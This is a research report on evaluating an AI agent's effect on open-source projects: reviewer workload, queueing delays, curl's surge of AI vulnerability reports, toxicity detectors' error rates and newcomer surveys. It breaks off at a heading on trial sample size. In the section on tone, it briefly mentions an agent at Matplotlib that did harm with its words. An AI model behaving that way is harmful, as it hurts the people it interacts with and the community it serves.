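When a newcomer opens a pull request, someone has to read it, but a project's public record doesn't show how much time and attention this takes. GitHub stores when a pull request opened, who commented and when it closed. Evaluators have to estimate reviewers' work from those events or ask the reviewers.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
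|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | How much work reaches each person | How hard each review is, and which reviewers have quit |
| Comments and review rounds per pull request | How much discussion a change needs | Reading that produces no comment |
| Time to first human response | How long contributors wait for attention | All the work after the first reply |
| Time to close | How long contributors wait for a decision | How much of that time anyone spent working |
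| Self-reported hours | All the work, including private discussion | Whatever people forget or misjudge |

Time to close is easy to misread because rejecting bad work quickly makes a project look efficient. Suppose maintainers decide on 40 pull requests a month, after four days on average. Strangers' agents then open 40 more, and the maintainers reject each of those after six hours. The average falls to 2.1 days, although the original 40 were decided no faster and the maintainers had 40 extra rejections to make.

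*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* covers 1,786 pull requests whose title or label marked them as "slop", meaning low-quality generated work. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours. Maintainers merged only 11, after a median of 3.3 days. They gave no reason for closing or flagging the work in 439 cases, about a quarter of the total, although the paper's abstract describes this as most of the pull requests. Two projects accounted for 339 of the 439. The researchers suspect fatigue, but a policy of not answering such pull requests would produce the same pattern.

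Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the outset in only 13.9% of these pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. An evaluator who estimated the load from AI by counting disclosed work would miss most of this sample. The monthly number of flagged pull requests rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, perhaps partly because the word "slop" became popular. Flagged pull requests appeared in only 76 of the 10,000 projects searched, but that is a minimum, since many maintainers reject bad work without using the word.

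A fast first reply can also be followed by a lot of work. Stenberg (2025), who leads the curl project, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that someone on its seven-person security team replied to reports of security flaws within an hour on average. Working out whether a report was right then took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Evaluators should exclude bots' instant replies, which can make the wait for a person look shorter than it was.

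The number of pull requests each reviewer handles can stay flat while a project loses reviewers and its backlog grows. If six people review 60 pull requests a month and two of them leave, the other four may still review ten each and leave 20 waiting. Evaluators should therefore also report how many reviewers are active and how many pull requests nobody has answered.

Comment counts are ambiguous too. A maintainer may spend an hour on a difficult change and write only "looks good", while ten comments on a beginner's first attempt may be the kind of teaching the project wants. Self-reported hours cover both cases, but people misremember, and someone who dislikes the agent may overestimate how much time it takes.

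### Why a small increase can hurt

Reviewers who are coping well can fall far behind after only a modest increase in work. Suppose a project's reviewers can handle 50 pull requests a week. Pull requests arrive at random, some take much longer to review than others, and the reviewers take them in order of arrival. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from opening to decision, in weeks, is:

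1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

| Arrivals per week | Spare capacity | Average time to a decision | Average number awaiting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.7 days | 4 |
| 47 | 3 | 2.3 days | 16 |
| 49 | 1 | 7 days | 49 |

When arrivals rise from 40 to 47, an increase of less than a fifth, the average time more than triples because spare capacity falls from ten to three. Reviewers need that spare capacity to catch up after a busy week, and they cannot save up idle hours from a quiet one. At 50 arrivals or more, the queue never reaches a stable length.

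Longer reviews have the same effect as extra arrivals. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If the average review took only 5% longer, the team's capacity would fall from 50 reviews a week to about 47.6. With 47 arrivals a week, the average time to a decision would then be 11 days.

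Newcomers can wait much longer than the average. Suppose 10 of the original 40 pull requests come from newcomers, and an agent adds the other seven. How long newcomers wait depends on whose work the reviewers take first:

| Order of review | Newcomers' average time before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 0.7 days | 2.3 days |
| Regulars and the agent first, then newcomers | 1.5 days | 8.6 days |
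| Regulars first, then newcomers, then the agent | 1.5 days | 1.8 days |

The overall average wait with the agent is 2.3 days in all three cases, so a dashboard showing only the average would hide that newcomers wait more than a week in one of them. Newcomers are more likely to abandon their pull requests when reviews take a long time. Reviewing the agent's work last is a simple precaution, since delays don't discourage an agent.

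The model leaves out that real reviewers skim when the queue is long, which shortens the wait but lowers quality, and that some contributors give up and leave the queue. But it is still a good reason to measure how close a project is to its limit before adding an agent. A queue this near capacity also takes months to reach its new average, so a short trial would understate the delay.

### What happened when an agent helped to review

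If reviewers are the bottleneck, an agent could do some of the reviewing. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to merge to a person. They compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who did not, across 3,937 Python projects, from March 2024 to February 2026. They used a difference-in-differences analysis that allowed for maintainers starting at different times.

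| Outcome after adoption | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests each maintainer reviewed per month | +10% |
| Comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests from people | +8% |
| Pull requests from bots | +5% |
| Lines added per pull request from a person | −14% |
| Files changed per pull request from a person | −34% |

The percentages are approximate, because the researchers added one to each monthly count before taking logarithms. For someone who had reviewed one pull request a month, the first estimate implies an increase to 1.2, not 1.1.

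The 8% average combines months with different results. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month after adoption, returned to their earlier level and then fell below the comparison group's, while pull requests from bots kept rising. The fall is less certain than the jump because estimates for the later months depend on the maintainers who adopted early. The study counted pull requests rather than contributors, so the fall could mean that newcomers left or that regulars opened fewer.

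Copilot's reviews had little association with how quickly maintainers merged people's pull requests. At any given moment, maintainers were about 4% more likely to merge a person's open pull request if Copilot had reviewed it. They were 21.5% less likely to merge a bot's open pull request if Copilot had reviewed it.

The figure for bots is not evidence about AI agents, because only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were agents, and they opened 1.7% of all pull requests. The other bots followed fixed rules. The comparison is also uneven, because the baseline includes pull requests from both people and bots. Maintainers may be slow to merge bots' work whether or not Copilot reviews it.

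Xu, Medappa and Tunc conclude that AI reviewers make review more efficient but add to maintainers' burden by encouraging more contributions. The evidence for extra activity is reasonably good, although maintainers may have turned Copilot on just as they were getting busier. The evidence for extra burden is weaker, because the study did not measure time. If Copilot shortened each review by 10%, a maintainer could review 10% more pull requests in slightly less time than before. The increase in comments doesn't prove extra burden either, since the count may include Copilot's own comments, which a maintainer can skim.

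An agent that speeds up review can attract enough new work to use up the time it saves. Evaluators should track how many pull requests arrive as well as how long each one takes to review.

### Who creates the extra work

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written largely by AI. Of the respondents, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since largely AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers were a major problem according to 25.9%.

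The survey also provides evidence of extra work per pull request. Respondents considered a change that had passed its automatic tests and claimed to tidy up code without altering what it does. If the change came from a person, 52.3% would probably accept it without asking for more explanation, compared with only 19.7% if it came from an AI. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

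Rahman and colleagues call the cause "reviewability debt", the work that falls to reviewers when a change looks complete but lacks an explanation, evidence of testing or someone to maintain it. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The sample is not representative, because the researchers recruited partly from projects known to receive agents' work and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. But the complaint identifies a gap in the public record, which doesn't show how much checking the author did before requesting review.

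Contributors' experience seems to affect reviewer load. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people who used coding agents. It split these people into a more experienced and a less experienced half by their average rate of commits since joining GitHub. Pull requests from the less experienced half changed about 1.5 times as many files, received 4.52 times as many review comments, took 5.16 times as long to merge and had a 31% lower acceptance rate.

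These figures do not show how much of the extra load AI caused, because everyone in the study used an agent and beginners needed more help from reviewers long before agents existed. The measure of experience is also crude, because a veteran whose past work is all private would count as a beginner. Some large ratios come from small numbers. On routine maintenance, the less experienced group averaged 0.86 comments per pull request and the experienced group averaged 0.13, which suggests that many of the experienced group's pull requests received hardly any review, perhaps because some of these people were working in their own projects.

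To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare beginners who use agents with similar beginners who don't. Until they do, the study supports reporting reviewer load separately for newcomers and regulars. Otherwise, a project that attracts more beginners will look as though its agent has made reviewing harder.

Overloaded reviewers may also accept less from people they don't know. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of those contributors' work may have been worse, but an honest beginner faces the same lower odds of having work merged.

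### curl's better reports brought more work

Load can grow even as contributions improve. The curl project used to pay bug bounties to people who found security flaws. In September 2025 it was getting three or four reports a week. According to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news report, many described flaws that AI had made up, and the share describing real vulnerabilities had fallen from over 15% to under 5% by January 2026. On 1 February curl ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the site where it received reports.

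Reports kept coming after the payments ended. curl returned to HackerOne, and by summer the team was so overloaded that it took no vulnerability reports in July, even though fabricated reports had practically stopped by then. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the new reports are usually accurate, though much too long, and that the team cannot responsibly ignore them. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the work at hours to days per report. Better reports take longer, presumably because a maintainer can quickly dismiss an obvious fabrication but has to investigate a plausible claim.

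The worst stretch came in late October, when curl received about ten reports a day for several days, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. In *Daniel's week* of October 24, Stenberg (2026) writes that he spent most of that week sorting them out. On October 26, curl began asking people to report minor flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that each report will take as much work as before, but hopes that more people will share it.

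curl has also asked for some of the work. In early November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had joined voluntarily, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in a single email, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes. By 14 November the team had confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and considered nearly all the rest ordinary bugs, according to *Daniel's week* of November 14 (2026). A week later Stenberg reported a calmer spell, with eight new reports and no confirmed vulnerabilities among them. The latest news, in *Daniel's week*, of December 5 (2026), is that reports are still numerous and 19 vulnerabilities await publication. The scanner has sent another 25 findings, which the team has put off until after its next release.

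If curl had tracked only the share of reports that were worth reading, it would have seen an improvement just as its maintainers were reaching their limit. A yearly average would also have understated the problem, because ten reports a day for a week are far harder to handle than seventy spread over several months. Evaluators should therefore report the busiest weeks as well as the average.

Some of the extra review load at curl comes from new contributors, whom the project wants. By 21 November it had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, already a record, and five newcomers had at least ten commits each (*Daniel's week* of November 21 (2026)). Stenberg thinks the public reports gave people more ways to start and that AI gave many of them help and confidence. He now spends more time reviewing than he is used to and considers it worthwhile. So an increase in review time is hard to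 judge without knowing whether newcomers are staying.

### Why maintainers' experiences differ

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database query engine DataFusion and two related projects, is far less happy with his newcomers. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes contributors who open ten or more pull requests in a day and answer his comments within minutes with what looks like unedited AI text. Longtime contributors often wait weeks for his reviews, although he admits that he also starts too many things at once.

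Lamb used to put new contributors first, as an investment in the community. He now plans to favour people who use the software, past contributors, work that others have already approved, and established GitHub accounts. He recognises this makes it harder for newcomers to build a record, but believes motivated ones will find a way. In the queue example, newcomers waited 8.6 days when both established contributors' work and the agent's work went ahead of theirs.

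Miguel de Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, his library for building terminal programs, and he is grateful for many of them. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. Users who once sent complaints now send proposed solutions. Before reading a change closely, he runs it through two AI review tools, which often find problems that would take him hours to trace. He too has had contributors paste his comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, and he says even an occasional case can enrage a maintainer.

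Agents made it possible for Ben Balter to return to his WordPress plugin, which he had almost abandoned. He made four commits to it in 2024. From January to early November 2026, it received 756 commits, including 478 from agents working for him. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) says that he read every change carefully and that the agents took over the chores that had kept him away.

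These accounts probably differ mainly in who controls the agent. Balter decides when his agents work and can stop them when he is tired. Lamb receives the output of other people's agents, whose owners save time whether or not he does. De Icaza also receives work from strangers, but he uses agents to check it and doesn't describe a volume of work like Lamb's.

Control does not guarantee less work, however. In *You will be busier by a lot*, Biberovic (2026) reports that Jorge Castro found that running Bluefin, a Linux desktop system, with agents brought faster releases but more work. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) says that using agents to sort incoming pull requests has changed how he spends his time, but that human review has not become faster. All of these people chose to write or speak about their experience, and none of their accounts compares timed work with and without an agent.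 The accounts are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what an average maintainer will experience.

### Net human minutes

A better measure would count both the time an agent takes and the time it saves:

net minutes = minutes people spend because of the agent − minutes the agent saves them

A positive result means the agent takes more of people's time than it saves. Minutes spent include time reading its pull requests, approving its actions, correcting its answers and reviewing any extra contributions it attracts. Minutes saved include time people would otherwise have spent on repairs and replies.

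Time savings are easy to exaggerate. An agent's repair that would have taken a maintainer two hours saves that time only if the maintainer would otherwise have done it. Judging by his four commits in 2024, Balter would not have written most of those 478 commits himself. They may be very valuable to the plugin's users, but they are mostly extra work completed, not time saved, and evaluators should report the two separately.

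They should also separate authors' time from reviewers'. Robertson (2026), in *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?*, would count both. She gives the example of a change that takes five minutes to draft with AI and half an hour of a reviewer's time to decide what to test. Suppose the same change would have taken two hours to write by hand and 15 minutes to review. AI then cuts the combined time from 135 minutes to 35 but doubles the reviewer's time.

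The same problem can arise within a team. Here is an invented week in a project with three maintainers:

| Maintainer | Minutes spent because of the agent | Minutes saved | Net minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews most pull requests | 300 | 60 | +240 |
| Answers users' questions | 30 | 240 | −210 |
| Fixes bugs | 60 | 180 | −120 |
| **Total** | **390** | **480** | **−90** |

The team saves an hour and a half, but its main reviewer loses four hours. Evaluators should therefore report the figure for each person as well as the total. In a small project everyone will know who the main reviewer is, so the maintainers should agree beforehand on who may see the individual figures.

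To collect these figures in the foundation's trial, evaluators could ask maintainers in both groups to keep a short diary during a few randomly chosen weeks. The diary should record the minutes spent on each activity, such as reviewing newcomers' work, reviewing the agent's work, mentoring and fixing bugs. Diaries from random weeks depend less on memory than a survey at the end, and would include some busy periods. To check the diaries, reviewers could also time their reviews of a random tenth of pull requests.

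Total hours alone would be misleading, because many volunteers have a fixed amount of time to give. A maintainer with five free hours a week may still work five hours under the new permission, but spend four of them reviewing instead of two. The trial should therefore compare the groups' hours on each activity. As with the trial's other outcomes, this comparison will show only the effect of dropping approval.

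The foundation should pay most attention to the reviewer whose load increased the most. In the queue example, reviewers could handle 50 pull requests a week. If someone who does a quarter of that work quits, capacity falls to 37.5 a week, and the queue will keep growing even if the project removes the agent and goes back to receiving 40 a week.

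## Measuring tone

A reviewer who spends four extra hours a week reviewing an agent's work may start giving beginners three-word answers. Every review could still arrive on time, so none of the workload measures would show the change. Evaluators therefore need to measure tone separately, and they first have to decide whose messages to include.

### Who is speaking to whom

Once an agent joins a project, its discussions contain three kinds of exchange, which studies often merge:

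| Exchange | Example | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to people | The agent thanks a beginner for a bug report | The developer edited the agent's instructions |
| People to the agent | A maintainer calls the agent's fix useless | People like the agent more or less than before |
| People to people | A maintainer answers a beginner's question | Members treat each other differently |

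Only the exchanges between people are fully a community outcome. The other two still matter, since an agent can do harm with its words, as the one at Matplotlib did. But an agent becoming more polite is not evidence that anyone in the project has become kinder, because a developer can change the agent's tone overnight.

Counting an agent's comments together with people's can make a project look friendlier than it is. Suppose people write 1,000 comments a month and 10 of them, or 1%, are hostile. If an agent then adds 1,000 courteous comments, the hostile share falls to 0.5%, but people receive as much abuse as before. Evaluators should therefore label each comment by author and addressee. The addressee will sometimes be unclear. For example, "this is garbage" on a pull request that an agent wrote under a person's name could be aimed at the agent or the person. Evaluators can compute the hostile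 share with and without such comments.

### What hostility looks like in software projects

Hostile comments in software projects often contain no swearing. In *Did You Miss My Comment or What?*, Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022) closely read 100 toxic GitHub issues, defining toxicity as language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Insults were the most common type, with 55 cases. In 25 cases, users acted entitled, demanding free work as if they had paid for it. Another type was arrogance, with 21 cases, such as telling someone who asked about a standard to Google it. Unprofessional comments, such as crude jokes, appeared in 23 cases, and trolling in 17. Some issues fell into several groups. About half of the issues, including 31 of the 55 with insults, had no expletives.

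These counts do not show how common each type is on GitHub. The team found the issues partly with a detector biased towards strong language, and partly by looking for locked or deleted discussions and mentions of a code of conduct. Quiet condescension that nobody reported would rarely turn up this way.

Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, studied 1,545 emails about rejected changes to the Linux kernel. Most were purely technical, but two-thirds of the rest were uncivil, most often showing frustration, name-calling or impatience. This sample is probably close to the worst case, because the emails were about rejections and the mailing list is famously blunt.

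General sentiment tools misclassify these discussions because they score whether words sound positive or negative, not how one person is treating another. Programmers "kill" processes and "dump" memory, and in *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) list both words among those that can mislead a detector. They also found that discussions can start to go wrong with exaggerated courtesy, such as "I'm terribly sorry, but", which a sentiment tool may well score as polite.

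Missing context can mislead people too. At a Linux conference, Ferreira and colleagues showed participants three emails they had also run through two sentiment tools. The tools agreed on only one email, which both rated negative. Half of the participants considered that email civil and 30% uncivil. Its recipient, who was in the room, explained that the sender was a colleague of 20 years and not a native English speaker. Anyone labelling the email from the archive would have had to guess its tone without that context.

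### How accurate the detectors are

Sarker, Turzo and colleagues (2022) found in *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR* that general-purpose toxicity detectors do poorly on code review comments. They built ToxiCR specifically for software discussions. Sarker (2022) reports in *‘Who built this crap?’* that it was right 95.8% of the time on 19,571 comments that people had labelled. Its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 90.7%, and its recall (the share of toxic comments it found) was 87.4%.

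Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, then ran ToxiCR on 101.5 million pull request comments. It flagged 0.74% of them, and a manual check of 600 flagged comments found that 88.8% were toxic. ToxiCR did much worse on bug reports. Imran and Sarker (2025), in *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, read 186 discussions it had flagged and judged only 80 to be toxic, even though they had favoured discussions with very high scores or that a second model had also flagged. Some false alarms came from stack traces, the logs that programs produce when they fail, which contained terms like ".ass" and "nerd-font". Bug discussions also averaged more than ten comments each, and one wrongly flagged comment is enough to flag the whole discussion.

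Newer detectors can fail in the same way. Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, report that their detector, ToxiShield, scored 97% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, retrained it with the published code and tested it on 5,000 GitHub conversations, where its F1 for toxic conversations was 14.8%. It often flagged isolated frustration regardless of the rest of the discussion. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ToxiShield was trained on code review comments rather than whole conversations, but an evaluator could easily make the same mistake of using a detector on a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

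Using a much larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Rahman and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. It correctly classified all 696 harmless conversations but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Its overall accuracy was still 89%, because most of the conversations were harmless.

### A small model, a validator and two human readers

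Rahman and colleagues instead combined a small model with a limited amount of human work. In a single pass, a 14-billion-parameter model labels each conversation toxic or harmless and scores it from 0 to 10 on eight features, including hostility towards people, harsh criticism of code, dismissiveness, escalation and signs of agreement. A second program, the validator, uses only those eight scores to predict whether the label is wrong. People then read the conversations it flags.

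The validator learned from the 898 labelled conversations which combinations of scores, such as rising tension without open insults, tend to accompany the model's errors. In tests it found 69% of the model's errors. Of the simpler checks, asking the model to rate its own confidence found at most 14%, and comparing its labels with a second model's found 5%, so a project cannot assume that a label is reliable just because two models agree on it.

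The team applied this method to 124,757 conversations in 340 active projects from January 2024 to January 2025. The validator flagged 1,874 of them, which two researchers read in about 16 hours of work. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them from harmless to toxic. The final count was 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76% of the total.

To find remaining errors, the researchers read 5,000 conversations that the validator had not flagged and found 11 wrong labels. They estimate that 99.90% of all labels are correct. But toxicity is so rare that labelling every conversation harmless would be 99.24% accurate, so the number of missed toxic conversations is more useful. Four of the 4,800 conversations labelled harmless were toxic, which suggests about 100 missed cases overall (with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 260), in addition to the 946 already found.

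Several of their findings affect how an evaluator should compare projects:

- The monthly rate ranged from 0.62% to 1.08% and was highest around the end of 2024. A before-and-after study of an agent could easily mistake a swing like that for its effect.
- Toxicity appeared in 1.19% of pull requests that maintainers did not accept and 0.23% of those they did. An agent that leads maintainers to reject more of people's work could therefore raise hostility without saying anything unpleasant.
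- Sixteen people took part in a quarter of the toxic conversations. Fifteen were administrators of at least one project, and all sixteen had written toxic comments themselves. In a small project, one maintainer's holiday could look like an improvement in tone.

The human review also showed a much stronger link between discussion length and toxicity than the small model's labels alone would have, because the model had missed toxicity mostly in longer discussions. If an agent makes discussions longer or shorter, a detector's errors may therefore differ between projects with and without the agent.

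### Why most alarms can be false

When hostility is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a project's 10,000 comments are toxic, and a detector has 89% recall and 97% specificity, meaning it flags 89% of toxic comments and leaves 97% of harmless ones alone. It finds 89 of the 100 toxic comments but also flags 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 89 of its 386 flags, or 23%, are correct.

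Those figures are close to ToxiCR's published performance, which implies a specificity of about 98%. For the 101.5 million pull request comments, the hand check implies a specificity of about 99.9%, presumably because most ordinary comments are clearly harmless. With that specificity, the example would have about 10 false alarms instead of 297, and 90% of the flags would be correct. A detector's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how often it wrongly flags ordinary comments in the project being measured.

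An agent can change what those ordinary comments contain. Suppose it starts attaching error logs to its bug reports, and people quote them in their replies. More harmless human comments now include words such as "kill" and "dead", and specificity slips from 97% to 96%. The table compares this with a real doubling of hostility:

| | Toxic comments | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
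| Before the agent | 100 | 89 | 297 | 386 |
| People quote the agent's logs | 100 | 89 | 396 | 485 |
| Hostility doubles | 200 | 178 | 294 | 472 |

The change in vocabulary raises the number of flags by 26%, slightly more than a doubling of hostility would. Conversely, if an agent moves technical arguments out of human conversation, false alarms fall, which makes the project seem friendlier.

Evaluators can correct for false alarms if they know how the detector performs:

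true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In the original example, this gives (0.0386 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.89 + 0.97 − 1) = 1%, the true share. But if an evaluator keeps using 97% after people have begun quoting logs, the formula turns the 485 flags into an estimated 2.2%, more than twice the true share. The foundation should therefore have people check random samples of flagged and unflagged comments from both groups, before and during the trial, without knowing which group each comment came from. It can also remove quoted text, code and logs first, which should prevent many of the false alarms.

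### Why a thread may end in thanks

In *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development*, Vaccargiu, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people's emotions change after a bot joins a discussion. They examined ten Ethereum-related projects, using a model that scores each comment on 27 emotions. In 1,511 threads, they compared what people wrote before the first bot comment with what people wrote after the last one.

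Finding the bots was difficult. The automatic search flagged 337 accounts, but a manual check showed that 243 of them belonged to people and that the search had missed 11 real bots. The team used only the 105 confirmed bots, so these errors should not have affected the results much.

After the bots commented, the average gratitude score of people's comments rose by 42%, from about 0.057 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average confusion score fell by 19%. Vaccargiu and colleagues call this strong evidence that bots systematically alter the discussion that follows, but acknowledge that tone might change naturally as a thread progresses.

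That natural change could explain the whole result. People open a thread because something is broken or unclear, and they often close it by thanking whoever helped. The end of a thread would therefore show less confusion and more gratitude than the start, even if the bot had only reported that the tests had passed. The thanks might also be addressed to the bot.

Their significance test does not rule this out. They measured the distance between the emotional profiles before and after the bot, then tested whether it was greater than zero. A distance cannot be negative, and any two sets of comments differ a little, so almost any collection of threads would pass, with or without bots.

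A better comparison would measure the change over the same stretch of similar threads that no bot joined. If gratitude also rose by 42% in those threads, the bots would have contributed nothing to the increase. The foundation's trial could provide a stronger comparison because it randomly selects which projects let the agent post without approval. It should compare all human discussion in the two groups, including threads the agent never entered, because an overworked maintainer may be curt with people anywhere in the project.

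### How reviewers react to agents

Two studies from 2026 measured how reviewers write about agents' pull requests. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared comments on agents' and people's work, using 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. Most comments on both were neutral. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more neutral or positive towards agents.

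The lower level of anger supports that reading, but the extra sadness does not. The emotion model was trained on general English, so it may also have misclassified technical remarks. Reviewers may see little point in getting angry at software. If so, the result is weak evidence of whether they like working with agents, and no evidence of how they treat the next human contributor.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compared reactions to five agents by applying a sentiment model trained on software discussions to 24,813 English comments. Cursor's descriptions of its changes contained many polite phrases, such as "please" and "happy to", yet it received the highest share of negative comments. Reviewers still merged 65% of its pull requests, the second-highest rate of the five. Claude Code received the highest share of positive comments.

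This shows why an agent's own courtesy is a poor substitute for measuring people's reactions. It isn't evidence that politeness annoys people, because different agents work on different tasks in different projects. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that neutral comments on unmerged work may mean reviewers barely engaged with it. A maintainer who has given up on an agent and writes "closing" would look calmer than one who still cares enough to argue.

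### People who leave do not post

Counting hostile comments can make a project look less hostile than it is, because some people leave instead of replying. In the Linux emails, Ferreira and colleagues found that the target of an uncivil comment most often stopped taking part in the discussion. Suppose ten newcomers each receive a contemptuous reply in March and all ten answer angrily, which makes 20 hostile comments. In April, ten more newcomers receive the same treatment but leave without answering. The number of hostile comments falls to 10, although the maintainers were just as unpleasant.

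Rare comments can also affect a lot of people. Imran and colleagues cite a 2024 GitHub survey in which 64% of developers had experienced or witnessed negative interactions, and 21% said that such interactions had led them to stop contributing. Even at a toxicity rate of 0.76%, someone who read 135 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 64% chance of coming across at least one toxic one.

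Evaluators should therefore count people as well as comments. For each newcomer, the foundation could record whether anyone was hostile or dismissive to them, whether any person replied, and whether they wrote anything afterwards. It should divide each total by the number of newcomers, so that those who leave after one bad reply stay in the calculation. The results will still leave out bystanders who read the exchange and decided not to join.

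### Signs of friction in the logs

Researchers at Google have tried to detect bad code reviews without reading what people wrote in them. *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill et al., 2020) defines "pushback" as the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. The researchers surveyed 1,317 of the company's developers, including 606 who rated a review of their own code. The survey asked about five feelings: frustration, interpersonal conflict, a reviewer withholding approval for too long, excessive demands for changes, and reluctance to submit similar work again.

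They then compared the answers with three measures from the company's logs. They flagged a review if reviewers spent more than 48 minutes on it, the author spent more than 112 minutes getting it through, or it took at least nine rounds of comments. Each cut-off marked roughly the longest tenth of reviews. When a review had all three flags, 49% of authors reported at least one of the five feelings, compared with 7% when it had none.

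The flags caught between 87% and 100% of the reviews that provoked each feeling, but only 6% to 11% of flagged reviews had provoked it. Some long reviews were good teaching, and one code author praised a reviewer who had suggested many better solutions. The sample deliberately included extra flagged reviews, so in ordinary use the flags would probably miss more cases and raise a smaller share of false alarms. Egelman and colleagues recommend the measures for pointing out reviews that might need attention. That limit is sensible because the measures are too imprecise to show that an agent has made people unhappy.

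The number of comment rounds is the only one of these three measures that open-source projects can compute from public data. An agent that reviews code could add four rounds to every pull request even if nobody was quarrelling, so evaluators should count only the rounds in which a person commented. A rise in that count would be a reason to read those discussions and talk to the people in them.

### Asking people how they were treated

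The survey that the foundation sends newcomers a month after their first pull request can also reach those who never replied to a rude comment. It works best when it asks about a particular event, so the foundation could add these questions:

- Leaving aside the difficulty of the code, how frustrating was it to get this pull request through review?
- Did any reply feel hostile or dismissive, and did it come from a person or the agent?
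- Did anyone wrongly suspect you of being an AI?
- Would you feel comfortable opening another pull request here?

The first question adapts one of Google's, which offered the answers "none", "a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot" and "don't know". Egelman and colleagues counted only "a moderate amount" and "a lot" as frustration. The foundation should set a similar rule before it sees any answers.

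Newcomers who felt worst may be the least likely to respond. If 60 of 100 newcomers respond and 6 of them felt badly treated, that is 10% of respondents, but the number among all 100 could be from 6 to 46. The foundation should publish that range and the response rate for each group. If the response rate is lower where the agent posts without approval, the two groups' averages are not comparable, and the lower rate may be a sign of unhappiness.

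An average can also hide bad treatment of particular groups. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) found that the amount of pushback Google's developers received varied with all four characteristics. If maintainers become suspicious of awkward English after an agent arrives, non-native speakers could be treated much worse while the overall score barely changes. The foundation could let newcomers describe themselves in the survey if they wish, and report results only for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

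Maintainers need a separate survey. pyOpenSci, an organisation that supports scientific Python software, held a discussion with fifteen maintainers at the 2026 EuroPython conference. Wasser (2026) writes in *When the Human Disappears* that the organisers expected to hear about the time it takes to review AI-assisted code, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human connection. Many had found it rewarding to help someone fix a bug and watch their skills grow, but now they often could not tell whether a contributor was a person who wanted to learn. One had suspected a contributor of being an agent and later found out that the contributor was a person.

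This was a pilot with fifteen people who had chosen to spend two hours on the subject, so it cannot show how common the feeling is. Much of the discussion was also about strangers' agents, which might differ from a project's own labelled agent. But a toxicity score could miss the problem the participants described, because the exchanges may be polite.

The foundation could ask maintainers in both groups how often in the past month they helped a person they would like to work with again, and whether they doubted that a contributor was human. It should consider the answers alongside the number of people each newcomer exchanged messages with, because hostility between members will also fall if they stop talking to each other.

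## How much data a trial needs

The foundation's trial covers 60 projects and about 1,200 newcomers, too few to give a harmless agent a fair chance of passing the retention test. This is mainly because newcomers to the same project tend to behave alike, so adding another newcomer from a project already in the trial provides less information than adding one from a new project.

### The calculation for 60 projects

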